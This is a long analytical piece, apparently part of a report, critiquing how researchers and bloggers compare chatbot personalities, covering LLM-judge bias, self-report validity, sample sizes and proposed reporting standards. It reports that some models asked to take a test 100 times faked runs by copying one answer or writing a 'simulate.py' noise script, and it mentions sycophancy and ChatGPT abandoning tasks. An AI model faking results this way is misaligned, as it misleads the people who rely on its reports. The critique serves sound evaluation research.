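Relying on LLM judges alone can mislead researchers. Responsiveness, a broad trait close to being a good assistant, is an example. Models' self-reports of it correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings, with an interval well clear of zero, but at 0.18 with people's ratings. Without the human ratings, a researcher could reasonably have concluded that models know how responsive they are.

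The models' descriptions of themselves and the judges' ratings may agree partly because the models and the judges, which developers train in broadly similar ways, have learned the same idea of what a good assistant looks like. A model may describe itself in terms of that ideal, and a judge may reward replies that resemble it, even where people reading the same replies notice something else.

Adding more judges does not solve this. Suppose that judge $k$'s rating of a model consists of the behaviour $\theta$ that people would see, a bias $s$ common to all LLM judges and an error $e_k$ of its own. The average of $K$ judges is

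$$\bar J = \theta + s + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k$$

Adding more judges shrinks the last term but does not shrink $s$. Checking whether the judges agree cannot detect $s$, because a shared bias makes them agree more. Contreras barred judges from rating their own developer's models, which deals with favouritism towards a brand but does not reduce the bias that all the judges share.

Length, formatting and exclamation marks did not explain the result either. When Contreras controlled for them, the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings rose to 0.67. Length did affect how the judges rated verbosity. Those ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people, who seem to have reacted more to unnecessary material than to length itself.

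The evidence for a common bias is still thin. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was statistically significant at $p = 0.04$, in a single test that Contreras did not correct for the number of comparisons. A second check starts from the assumption that self-reports, people and judges all reflect one underlying trait, with loadings $a$, $c$ and $b$ between 0 and 1. The correlation between self-reports and people would then be $ac$, and

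$$ac \;\geq\; (ab)(bc)$$

because $b^2$ cannot exceed 1. The right-hand side is the product of the judges' two correlations, about 0.32, and the observed 0.18 falls below it. With only 25 models, however, chance could produce a shortfall of that size, and Contreras calls the pattern suggestive rather than established. The practical advice does not depend on settling this. Whoever uses LLM judges to rate an abstract quality such as warmth should compare them with people on the same replies.

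This applies to commercial rankings as well. In several of its other tests, Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce bias towards models from a judge's own family. For AA-Briefcase, one judge from the panel decides each check. Such panels are a sensible precaution against favouritism, but for a ranking of flattery it matters more whether people would call the same replies flattering. LLM judges trained to be agreeable might classify a compliment as politeness.

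### Blind ratings from a company that sells personality tests

Human raters have expectations too, especially about famous brands. The simplest protection is to hide which model wrote each reply, and one commercial comparison, discprofiles.eu's *Two of the Three Biggest AI Chatbots Don’t Know Their Own Personality*, did this well. The testers collected 132 replies to workplace writing tasks from three chatbots. They removed anything that would identify the model, shuffled the replies and gave a sample to three consultants, who independently rated them for directness and focus. Each consultant also assigned every reply to one of the four styles of DiSC, a workplace personality test: dominance, influence, steadiness or conscientiousness. The testers revealed the models' names only after all the ratings were in.

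The site sells DiSC, so it has a commercial interest in showing that DiSC categories usefully describe even software. All three consultants hold DiSC certificates, so any agreement among them may show only that they learned the same system, much as LLM judges may agree because of similar training. Raters who had never heard of DiSC would have been a better check on whether other people can see the styles.

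The testers also asked each chatbot to describe its own style in DiSC's terms, and the headline comes from comparing those descriptions with the blind ratings. With four styles to choose from, a chatbot that guessed would be right a quarter of the time. If naming the consultants' style counts as a correct answer, the probability that exactly one of three guessing chatbots gets it right is

$$3 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^2 \approx 0.42$$

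So if none of the chatbots has any insight into its style, "two of the three" failing is as likely as all three failing, and more likely than any other result. The one that succeeded may have been lucky. The headline also carelessly assumes that each chatbot has a personality to know, when the consultants rated the style of workplace messages. The general finding that chatbots' self-descriptions are often wrong fits what Contreras found with many more models and no test to sell.

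### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions with questionnaires made for people. Han and colleagues (2025) had models fill in personality questionnaires and perform behavioural tasks in separate sessions with the same sampling settings. The questionnaire profiles were coherent but did not predict the models' choices. Another team found that chatbots' self-reports differed from the personality people perceived while talking to them.

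Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, argue that such tests were harder than they needed to be. Even in people, broad traits predict specific behaviour poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. People's stated intentions predict it much better, with a correlation of about 0.47. The team therefore based its questions on the theory of planned behaviour, which explains an action by a person's attitude to it, the social pressure they feel, how much control they think they have and what they intend to do. The new questions were about one task, such as whether the model intends "to flip cards carefully" in a particular card game, whereas a Big Five item is about whether the respondent is cautious in general.

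Eleven models answered these questions and then did four tasks. The first was the card game, which measures risk-taking. The second, based on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, tested whether models give way to social pressure, which the researchers used as their measure of sycophancy. The third compared a model's confidence in an answer at two stages, as a measure of honesty, and the fourth tested implicit bias. The questions and the task were in the same conversation, so the model had access to its earlier answers, but the researchers didn't tell it to act consistently with them. They varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt to get about 54 observations for each model and task.

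| Task | Correlation with task-specific self-report | Best correlation with a Big Five trait |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.07 |

The correlation averaged 0.40 across these three tasks, within the range for people. The Big Five traits did not predict results on the tasks. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a task, three were statistically significant, fewer than the roughly four expected by chance, and two of those three were in the wrong direction.

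On the fourth task, an implicit bias test, the correlation was −0.59, so a model gave more stereotyped answers on the runs where it expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as consistent with the theory. They had expected a negative correlation because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes overcompensate. But anyone who relied on the model's stated intention would have predicted less stereotyped answers on those runs. Including this task lowers the average correlation from 0.40 to 0.25.

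The results also differed greatly between models. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average correlation, at 0.75, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest, at −0.53. A general claim about how accurately Claude describes itself would therefore not hold for both versions.

These correlations are compatible with Contreras's because Kocielnik and colleagues compared each model with itself under different settings, while Contreras compared models with one another. Suppose that Alder turns over ten cards when it rates its caution at 2 and eight when it rates it at 3. Birch turns over 20 cards when it rates its caution at 4 and 18 when it rates it at 5. Within each model, higher stated caution always goes with fewer cards, so the self-reports predict the model's own play perfectly. But Birch claims to be more cautious than Alder and turns over about twice as many cards. A headline that ranks models therefore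 needs evidence from comparisons between models, like Contreras's.

The shared conversation also helps to produce the agreement. The questions in each task came in two opposite versions, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains, and models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just evaluated. An earlier answer that remains in the conversation can influence the next move in the same way. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore treat the shared conversation as the most favourable case. They repeated the experiment with the questions and the task in separate conversations, which is closer to how people would use a self-report to predict a chatbot's behaviour with its users.

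There, the link held for honesty and implicit bias but disappeared for sycophancy. The team traced the difference to how consistent each behaviour was. Under the same settings, a model's implicit bias was almost identical from one conversation to the next and its honesty was partly consistent, but its sycophancy was not consistent at all. Settings that made a model more sycophantic in one kind of conversation tended to make it less sycophantic in the other.

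Assigning the models a persona made their self-reports more consistent from one conversation to another, but it did not make their behaviour match those reports. Serapio-García warned of the same mismatch in the Gates Cambridge announcement.

Asking a model how much it flatters is therefore one of the worst ways to measure flattery. Some models may still flatter more than others on average, even if each model's flattery shifts unpredictably with its settings. To find that difference, a researcher would have to collect replies from many separate conversations with varied system prompts, because a ranking from one set of prompts under one setting could easily change under another.

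## Blog experiments with a handful of answers

Testing models with varied prompts and many separate conversations takes time and money, but anyone with access to a few chatbots can ask each of them the same question three times in an afternoon. ModelCompare, a site that compares AI models, published such an experiment on 22 October 2026. *Every AI model has the same “controversial” take on humans* (2026) reports the answers of 12 models asked for their most controversial opinion of people. Within a week, news sites in English, Spanish and Ukrainian were presenting the results as AI's opinion of people.

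### Twelve models and one opinion

ModelCompare summarizes the shared opinion as the view that people pick what their group believes and then invent the reasons. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote that "Humans are more loyal to belonging than to truth", and DeepSeek V4 Pro that humans "do not have principles; they have loyalties". Grok 4.7 refused once, and ModelCompare counted 29 of the remaining 35 answers (83%) as expressing this view. All 12 models gave it at least once, and seven gave it every time.

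The prompt strongly influenced the answers. According to Tech Times UK's *What Do AI Models Really Think of Humans?* (2026), ModelCompare asked for the model's "most controversial take about humans", told it to give its "own honest view, not a survey of opinions", and told it not to hedge. A request for controversy makes a kind or balanced answer unlikely, and the ban on hedging removes the qualifications a chatbot would normally add. The wording also presupposes that the model has an honest view to give. ModelCompare counted one answer from Muse Spark Open as an example of the shared opinion, although it begins "As an AI without personal beliefs".

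ModelCompare did not try a neutral prompt, as Tech Times UK points out, so nobody can tell how much of the agreement comes from the wording. Asking for the most generous opinion of humans might have produced just as much agreement on a flattering answer.

In the same experiment, ModelCompare also put the question to six image models, and 10 of the 12 resulting pictures showed gadget addicts ruining the environment, according to 24 Канал's *12 моделей ШІ дали оцінку людству і зійшлися на одній неприємній правді* (2026), a Ukrainian report. None of the 35 written answers mentions phones or the environment. ModelCompare suggests that the language models agree because they learned from much the same writing. The pictures would also fit this explanation if image models learned from different clichés, but the experiment did not test it.

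### Who decides that two answers match

ModelCompare grouped the answers by hand. Unlike many academic papers, it printed all 35 with their labels, so a reader can repeat the count.

Nine of the 29 "shared" answers do not mention a group, loyalty, status or any other social tie. They include GPT-6 Astra's complaint about "making convenience look like principle" and Qwen's "Most humans would rather feel righteous than be good." These nine answers are about self-deception, which is related to conformity but different from it. Without them, 20 of the 35 answers (57%) express the shared view, and only three models gave it every time. All 12 models still gave it at least once, so that part of ModelCompare's claim holds.

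The boundary between the shared view and other answers is also hard to follow in places. Muse Spark Open's statement that people prefer "a coherent delusion" to "a fragmented truth" counts as the shared view, but Mistral Large 4's statement that people construct myths because they cannot bear the truth does not. If two people had sorted the answers independently, without seeing which model wrote them, their disagreements would have shown how often such cases come up.

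Some bloggers use a model to decide whether two answers match. In Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026), 12 models gave their top three answers to questions such as which Irish castles are best, and Google's Gemini Flash did the matching. A Gemini model was also among the 12. Relying on a model is fairly safe for matching "Rock of Cashel" with "Cashel Rock", but much less so for matching opinions about human nature.

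Magic Numbers scored each model from 0 to 1 on its agreement with the other 11. Chinese models agreed more, averaging 0.47 against 0.38 for American ones. DeepSeek scored 0.59, and without it the Chinese average falls to 0.44, so that one model accounts for a third of the gap. The post's claim that Chinese models "seem to be more likely" to follow the consensus is suitably cautious.

### What three answers per model can show

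Readers may take the seven models that always gave the shared view for a distinct, more cynical group. Suppose instead that all 12 models had the same probability $q = 29/35$ of giving it. The expected number of models that would give it three times out of three is

$$12q^3 = 12 \times \left(\tfrac{29}{35}\right)^3 \approx 6.8$$

This is almost exactly the seven that ModelCompare found. GLM 5.3 and Mistral Large 4 gave the view only once each, but even if all 12 models were identical, about one would be expected to give it at most once. The experiment therefore offers little evidence that the models differ, which is consistent with ModelCompare's title but doesn't support an article about which model is the most cynical.

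Three answers are also weak evidence about any single model. A model that gave the shared view only 37% of the time would still give it in all three answers about one time in 20.

### From 12 models to 14

The figures changed as the story spread.

| Source and date | Models | Answers | Counted as the shared view |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelCompare, 22 October | 12 | 35 | 29 (83%) |
| RedUSERS, 26 October | 13 | 38 | 32 (84%) |
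| Tech Times UK, 29 October | 14 | 41 | 35 (85%) |

RedUSERS reported 32 of 38 and 24 Канал reported 29 of 35 on the same day, and neither had made a mistake. Tech Times UK quotes Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6.1 Terra, which were not among the original 12 models, and reports that both gave the shared view every time. These two models, with three such answers each, account for the whole change, including the rise from seven unanimous models to nine.

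The two additions are weaker support than the totals suggest. Their developers, Moonshot and OpenAI, already had models in the experiment, so the number of companies stayed at ten. Terra wrote that most people care more about "feeling like good people than about doing good", and Kimi wrote that they want to be the hero of their own story. Neither answer mentions a group, so including them stretches the category further. Tech Times UK accordingly describes a broader theme than ModelCompare did, with people's "own preferred narratives" alongside group loyalty and social approval.

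### What AI "really" thinks

ModelCompare's title overreaches with "every AI model", but the line below it gives the number of models, attempts and matching answers. Tech Times UK went further by asking in its headline what models "really think". Its subheading adds that the experiment "does not prove the claim about human behaviour". This is true, but a reader could accept that people are not all conformists and still believe that AI thinks they are. The article's text comes closer to addressing this when it describes the prompt as "deliberately provocative" and notes the missing comparison.

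The same mismatch appears in RedUSERS's *Las IA creen que no tenemos principios ni creencias verdaderas* ("AIs *believe* we have no principles or true beliefs", 2026), which explains in its first paragraph that models have no real opinions and generate one on request. 24 Канал overstated the experimenters' status by calling them "scientists" in its article description, though it cautioned in the last paragraph that the experiment is not rigorous proof. In the newsletter *Existentialist Slop*, Berard (2026) instead struck out "study" and wrote "blog post". Berard found the sameness of the answers more interesting than their content, and linked it to research on how AI makes groups' ideas more alike.

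An earlier post, Marginal Revolution's *What do the AIs think of us?* (June 2026), put the question in a similar way. It quoted a finding that leading models rated people as 1.69 points more neurotic than themselves on a five-point scale. The models rated people by answering "as a typical human", so the finding tests how they portray an average person. Part of the gap may be accurate, since people's neuroticism was 0.93 points above GPT-5's self-report in the figures that Sakai and colleagues compared. The rest could be exaggeration by the models or a difference between the questionnaires.

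### Six hundred runs, many of them copies

More runs would help with all of this, provided that the models actually do them. Bernard, who writes the blog Zonted, reported in 2026 that six AI models had each taken a personality test 100 times and that 597 of the 600 runs gave the result INTJ. INTJ, which stands for introverted, intuitive, thinking and judging, is one of 16 types in the Myers-Briggs system, which sorts people by four either/or choices. Many psychologists reject the system, as Bernard acknowledges.

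Claude Opus 4.7 took the test in 100 separate contexts and got INTJ 99 times. GLM, Grok and MiniMax each answered the questions once, and Bernard ran each model's answers through the scoring program 100 times. Half of the 600 runs were repeated scorings of three answer sheets. Scoring the same answers with the same key always gives the same result, but two of GLM's 100 runs gave a different type from the rest, so the procedure Bernard describes cannot have produced those two.

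Bernard disclosed this procedure, and readers who reach the caveats will learn that some of the runs could not have varied. But the summary at the top gives the total as 597 out of 600, which suggests far more evidence than there was.

### "The same person"

After a commenter suggested the Big Five, Bernard gave a 50-item questionnaire to four of the models and announced on Zonted that three of them were "practically the same person". Models that can write and run programs had been told to take the test 100 times and report the statistics, but he found that about a third of the runs were not real attempts. Some models answered once and copied the result. Others wrote a script that added random noise to one set of answers, and at least one of these scripts was named *simulate.py*.

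The noise makes a fake hard to recognise. If a model's single real score is $a$ and the script adds a random error $e_r$ with standard deviation $s$ to each of 100 fake runs, the average is

$$\bar x = a + \frac{1}{100}\sum_{r=1}^{100} e_r$$

The errors nearly cancel, leaving $a$. An analyst who believes the runs are real will calculate a standard error of $s/10$. But there is only one real observation, so the true uncertainty is the full variation in the model's scores between separate attempts. If both that variation and $s$ were three points, the average would look accurate to 0.3 points but would be accurate only to three.

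Gemini's first run was simulated and put it in a different cluster from the later, real run. The headline about three matching models therefore depends on Bernard having caught the simulation. He deserves credit for checking and for telling readers.

His method of checking has gaps, though. He treated a spread of zero as a sign of copying, but a model at temperature zero may give identical answers without copying. He also judged whether other runs were plausible by comparing their spread with that of Claude's real run. Grok's spread was two to five times as wide as the others', which should have raised suspicion by this standard. Saving each answer with the conversation that produced it would provide better evidence than any statistic.

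The scores themselves support the headline only in part. Each trait runs from 10 to 50 points. Bernard called the differences between Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini a rounding error, but Claude scored 16.7 for neuroticism and Gemini 10.1. One way to compare whole profiles is the distance

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{5}(a_t - b_t)^2}$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are two models' scores on trait $t$. Bernard's averages give these distances:

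| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.7 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 5.3 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | 13.5 |

Grok is indeed the furthest from each of the others. But Claude is almost as far from Gemini as from Grok, so "the same person" describes Claude and GPT-5.5 much better than it describes Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

The resemblance might also not last beyond the next release. Another online comparison, *If LLMs are all persona, whose persona are they?*, found that self-reported narcissism fell from 4.29 in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2.00 in a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it describes as a larger gap than any it measured between companies.

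### Another test, another headline

Bernard ran other tests, and his headline changed with the test. He reported on Zonted that each of the four models had a different dominant type on the Enneagram, which sorts people into nine types. The four models then scored as "secure" in 397 of 400 runs of an attachment questionnaire, according to Zonted's *I Made GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok Take the Attachment Test*. He explains the contradictions by saying that each test measures a different layer of AI personality, and calls the claim that every AI is the same "true but incomplete".

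The Enneagram result has simpler problems. Claude and GPT-5.5 had the same dominant type, the Investigator, and differed only in their second-highest score. Grok came out as a Challenger, but the data appendix of AgentTune's *We tested every frontier AI for a personality* lists it as "Grok+Slo". Slo is Bernard's own software for giving a model a blunt persona. With Slo, GPT-5.5's dominant type was the Challenger in 66 of 100 runs, compared with seven without it. Grok's label may therefore describe Slo as much as Grok. The GPT-5.5 comparison is the best experiment in the series because only the persona changed.

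The page promotes AgentTune, Bernard's collection of free files for changing a chatbot's style, by claiming that the result "makes the case for tuning". It also says the data contain only "honest administrations", yet the page includes the 597 out of 600.

A model's four-letter type also depends on how a researcher derives it. On AI Psychometrics, another site that tests models, a direct test mostly gave INTJ, while types calculated from Big Five scores were mostly ENFJ. The models' average Big Five scores, 81.6 out of 120 for extraversion and 104.3 for agreeableness, help explain the difference. If each scale has 24 items rated from 1 to 5, its midpoint is 72. A conversion that splits each scale there would turn the average extraversion score into an E, for extraverted, and the average agreeableness score into an F, for feeling.

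### The "most extreme" of eight models

A site can also rely on a published study for its authority. AI&gt;&lt;Humans's *Do AIs Have Personalities?* gave eight models what it calls the same test that Google DeepMind used. It names Grok 4.1 "the most extreme profile", likens Claude Sonnet to Samwise Gamgee and Mistral Large to Tony Stark, and describes its method as validated. The test was the Big Five Inventory, the shorter of the Cambridge team's two questionnaires, but the team did not validate it for any of these eight models.

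Grok is called the most extreme model because it scored the maximum of 5.0 on three traits. The questionnaire includes reverse-keyed items, so these scores reflect how Grok described itself and not just a habit of agreeing. But Gemini 3 Flash also scored the maximum on two traits and is described on the same page as having "the most uniformly extreme positive profile". Which model is more extreme depends on how one combines the trait scores.

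DeepSeek 3.2, the "only clearly introverted model", scored 2.88 for extraversion. That scale has eight items, so a single completed questionnaire with a total of 23 points gives

$$\frac{23}{8} = 2.875 \approx 2.88$$

The exact midpoint is 24 points. If the score comes from one questionnaire, as seems likely from the number, a single answer one step higher would have made DeepSeek neither introverted nor extraverted. The site doesn't give the prompt or the number of runs beside its results, but the project is open source and invites others to improve the method, so someone could repeat the test and report how much the scores vary.

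### GPT-4's winter break

Informal tests of a model's character made headlines well before these posts. In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, and some wondered whether it had learned from human writing that people slow down before the holidays. Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt according to CIO Dive, tested the idea by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task many times, with a system prompt that set the date in either May or December.

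Willison (2023) quoted the results on his blog on 11 December. Replies averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, with 477 replies for each month. A t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave $p < 2.28 \times 10^{-7}$.

The December replies were only 5% shorter, despite the very small p-value, and shorter code is not necessarily lazier. The p-value implies a standard deviation of about 630 characters, so the difference is about a third of a standard deviation. If lengths follow a bell curve, a random May reply would be longer than a random December reply about 59% of the time.

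Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that the t-test was unsuitable because the lengths do not follow a bell curve. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, he used a test suited to such data and found no statistical difference. SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* adds that he could not reproduce Lynch's result and thought the difference was too small for users to notice.

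The failed replication is a stronger objection than the uneven data, because a t-test is usually reliable on uneven data when each sample has 477 observations. But detecting an effect of this size with 80% probability takes about 140 replies per month, so a smaller replication could easily miss it. Lynch also tested only one change to the prompt. Comparing May with June, or swapping some other irrelevant word, would have shown whether GPT-4 Turbo reacted to winter or just to small changes in wording.

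Wccftech's *A Statistically Significant Test Proves That OpenAI’s GPT-4 Turbo is Particularly Lazy* presented a small difference in answer length as proof of a trait. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* gave the 5% figure and called the hypothesis "not proven". It also quoted OpenAI, which had acknowledged complaints about ChatGPT refusing or abandoning tasks and said the behaviour "certainly isn't intentional". Lynch's experiment, which used one task outside the chatbot, could not have explained those complaints even if its result had held up.

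## What the cases share, and what a comparison should show before it is published

Most of the mistakes in these headlines were visible on the day of publication. In six of the ten cases below, the correction was already in the press release or the paper, or came from the researchers.

| Case | What researchers measured | Headline or public claim | Qualification and its source |
|---|---|---|---|
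| Würzburg | Replies to users who describe manipulative behaviour | "Manipulative, self-centred, ruthless" | The adjectives describe the users (the release) |
| Mainz | Questionnaire answers and self-descriptions | "More conscientious, agreeable, and emotionally stable than humans" | The models "presented themselves as" such (the release) |
| Carnegie Mellon | Sharing in points games | "AI Is Learning to Be Selfish" | "Certain AI models" can behave this way (the university's text) |
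| Cambridge | Questionnaire answers by simulated respondents | "First scientifically validated" personality test | Valid only for some models under some prompts (the paper) |
| Nuclear crisis | Moves in 21 simulated games | AI "really likes using nuclear weapons" | Too few games for robust confidence (the paper) |
| Two languages | Big Five scores in English and Chinese | Chatbots may have a "dual personality" | The scores do not show real personalities (the researchers) |
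| Luxembourg | Questionnaires filled in as a therapy client | Models "score off the charts" | Anxiety almost vanishes with a neutral interviewer (the authors' revision) |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Moves in seven tournaments | Gemini is "strict and punitive" | Newer versions often reverse the order of the brands (Affonso) |
| ModelCompare | 35 answers to one provocative question | "Every AI model has the same 'controversial' take on humans" | No neutral question for comparison (Tech Times UK) |
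| Winter break | Length of replies dated May or December | GPT-4 Turbo is "Particularly Lazy" | A repeat of the test found no difference (Ian Arawjo) |

### Where the overstatement began

Sometimes the overstatement was in the paper itself. Khadangi and colleagues first argued that their models' answers went beyond role play, but narrowed the claim seven months later. Meyer and colleagues deny in their abstract that the profiles are properties of the models, but leave this open in their discussion. Affonso's figure of 33 times more defection came from dividing the wrong numbers.

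The universities in Würzburg, Mainz and Cambridge described the findings less carefully in their announcements than the researchers did in the papers. In other cases, only the press overstated the findings. The researchers who tested chatbots in English and Chinese warned against reading the scores as personalities, but a headline writer added the phrase "dual personality". Anthropic compared Claude with itself, but a magazine summary described this as a comparison with other companies' models.

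A reporter who reads the paper alongside the press release will catch what the press office added. Mistakes in the paper itself are harder to catch. Affonso's can be found with one division, but finding out how much the Luxembourg anxiety scores depended on the interviewer took 525 new sessions.

### Guidance that already exists

Psychologists worked out many of the rules long before chatbots existed. The main American reference is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which associations of educational researchers (AERA), psychologists (APA) and measurement specialists (NCME) publish together. The current edition dates from 2014, and AERA and NCME have been asking their members for comments on a revision.

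The AERA, APA and NCME standards apply validity to a particular interpretation and use of a test's scores, and call the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. "Scientifically validated chatbot personality test" makes the same mistake. The Cambridge team validated one interpretation of its scores. Using them to rank brands requires a different interpretation, which needs its own evidence.

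Guidance on testing AI is more recent and mostly concerns ability. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, shows how to separate the sources of variation in a benchmark result. It addresses common faults such as unstated assumptions and poorly quantified uncertainty, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a separate NIST draft, which covers how to choose a benchmark, run the test and report the results. This guidance is useful for personality research but needs some adapting, because an item such as "I like to go to parties" has no right answer, unlike a maths problem.

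Taken together with the cases, this guidance suggests nine standards for anyone who wants to publish a comparison of models' personalities.

### Versions, items and wording

A comparison should name the exact model version and the date of the test. GPT-3.5 Turbo looked like an extravert and its successors did not, so "ChatGPT is extraverted" was true only for a while. Even a precise name may not be enough without a date. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name in OpenAI's programming interface. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests.

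A comparison should report the model's settings along with its version. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model further on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When up to three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. When Kaplan switched off the reasoning that precedes each answer, the same model's behaviour shifted steadily with the share of harmful advice. Two laboratories could therefore publish opposite but accurate headlines about the same version if they tested it with different reasoning settings.

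The test should also have about as many reverse-keyed items as forward-keyed ones, so that a habit of giving high numbers cancels out. All seven items of the anxiety scale in the Luxembourg study are keyed in the same direction. The equivalent in a game is to shuffle the option labels, as Affonso did with random letters.

Meyer and colleagues found that reversing the answer scale for the whole questionnaire doesn't help. If every item is forward-keyed, a model that tends to pick high numbers will look anxious on the normal scale and calm on the reversed one, and neither version separates the habit from the trait. They suggest reversing the scale for only half the items, which would save researchers from writing new items, but nobody has tested this yet.

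A comparison should also vary wording, format and language, because a headline about a trait implies that the result holds across such changes. The openness scores of ChatGPT and DeepSeek did not hold when the language changed. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models with questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Answers were acceptably consistent when the team rephrased an item or changed the punctuation at the end of the prompt. They were much less consistent when the team reversed the order of the answer options, which should make little difference to a person.

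Researchers can't try every wording, but they can try several. Kaplan writes six paraphrases of most questions. If a ranking holds in all six, readers have some reason to think that it reflects the models rather than the wording of one question. If it holds in only three, researchers should report that.

### Why 600 answers may be worth 25

The fourth standard is to report uncertainty across prompts as well as across runs. Many of the studies and blogs repeated the same questions and treated every answer as new evidence. But a model that has answered a question once will probably answer it much the same way again. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, recalls a formula from survey research for this problem, the design effect:

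$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar n - 1)$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average number of answers per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same question. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

Suppose that a blogger asks a model 20 questions 30 times each and that $\rho = 0.8$. The design effect is $1 + 0.8 \times 29 = 24.2$, so the 600 answers provide about as much information as 25 independent ones. Another thousand runs of the same 20 questions would hardly change that number, whereas adding 20 new questions would almost double it.

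The choice of prompt and of LLM judge adds further uncertainty, which the usual calculation leaves out. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors in tests of safety and ideology were 53 to 70% smaller than corrected ones. After correction, a difference between two models that looked like three standard errors, and so unlikely to be due to chance, would shrink to between 0.9 and 1.4, which chance could easily produce.

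Kaplan recommends testing one model twice and comparing the results before comparing two models, a check that most of the cases lack. Any gap between the two runs is noise, because the true difference is zero, and a gap between two models means little unless it is clearly larger. The first version of Khadangi and colleagues' paper reported single scores, so readers could not tell how much of a gap was noise.

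### How many games a ranking needs

A study can also be too small to support a ranking even when every observation is independent. In the nuclear tournament, Claude won 67% of its 12 games against other models and Gemini won 33%. Suppose that these were the true rates. The number of games per model needed to detect the difference is

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{0.975}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_{0.80}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

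where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two win rates and $\bar p$ is their average. The value $z_{0.975} = 1.96$ sets the significance level at 5%. The value $z_{0.80} = 0.84$ sets the power at 80%, meaning that a study of this size would detect the difference four times out of five. With $p_1 = 2/3$ and $p_2 = 1/3$,

$$n = \frac{(1.96 \times 0.707 + 0.84 \times 0.667)^2}{(1/3)^2} \approx 34$$

With 12 games per model, the power is only about 36% by the same formula. The smallest gap that 12 games could reliably detect is roughly 77% against 23%. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can calculate before a study is run how many items it needs to detect a given gap.

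The 34 games have to be independent, and the games in the tournament were not. If the two models play only each other, it takes about 68 games to show that a model with a true win rate of two-thirds is better than its rival.

Questionnaires and writing tasks have an advantage here, since every model can answer the same questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error for two models A and B that share $n$ questions. If $d_i$ is the difference between their scores on question $i$, it is

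$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{n}}$$

If some questions draw more flattery than others from both models, their scores rise and fall together, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared variation. When the two models' scores are equally variable and correlate at $r$, the variance of the difference, $\mathrm{Var}(d)$, is $1 - r$ times what it would be if each model had its own set of questions. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the number of questions needed for the same precision.

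Researchers who find no difference should report how large a difference they could have missed. Otherwise, "the models are the same" may only mean that the study had too little data to detect a difference, as might have happened in a smaller repeat of the winter-break experiment.

### Behaviour, and who judges it

The fifth standard is to check scores against behaviour in the kind of task the headline will bring to mind. Contreras found that models' descriptions of themselves barely predicted how people would rank their replies. Jung and colleagues paired a sexism questionnaire with a task in which models wrote reference letters for men and women, and a racism questionnaire with one in which they recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in these tasks, and some of the correlations were negative. A newspaper that used the sexism questionnaire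 to name "the least sexist chatbot" could have picked one that wrote more stereotyped letters than its rivals.

Stories about questionnaires can still meet this standard. If researchers have only self-reports, the headline can use "describes itself as", which is what the Mainz release did one line below its subheading.

When a language model scores the behaviour, researchers also need to validate the judge. Raters may confuse two qualities that often occur together, such as warmth and flattery. *FIGS* (2026), a test for sycophancy, separates them with 50 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair have the same warm opening and the same reasoning, but one reaches the conclusion that the facts support and the other simply agrees with the user. A judge of sycophancy should flag only the second, while a judge that reacts to warmth will flag both. *FIGS* also gives examples of warm replies that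 another benchmark's scorer flagged as sycophantic but the *FIGS* judge did not.

Disagreement between judges doesn't show which one was right, so human raters are still needed. Under the AERA, APA and NCME standards, a study should report the raters' qualifications and training, whether they worked independently and how far they agreed. A ranking of chatbots should give the agreement figure separately for each model, since a judge may err more often on some than on others.

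### One hundred and forty chances to find something

The seventh standard is to correct for the number of comparisons. AI><Humans, the site that named Grok "the most extreme profile", gave eight models a test of five traits. Eight models make 28 pairs, so anyone looking for differences has

$$\binom{8}{2} \times 5 = 28 \times 5 = 140$$

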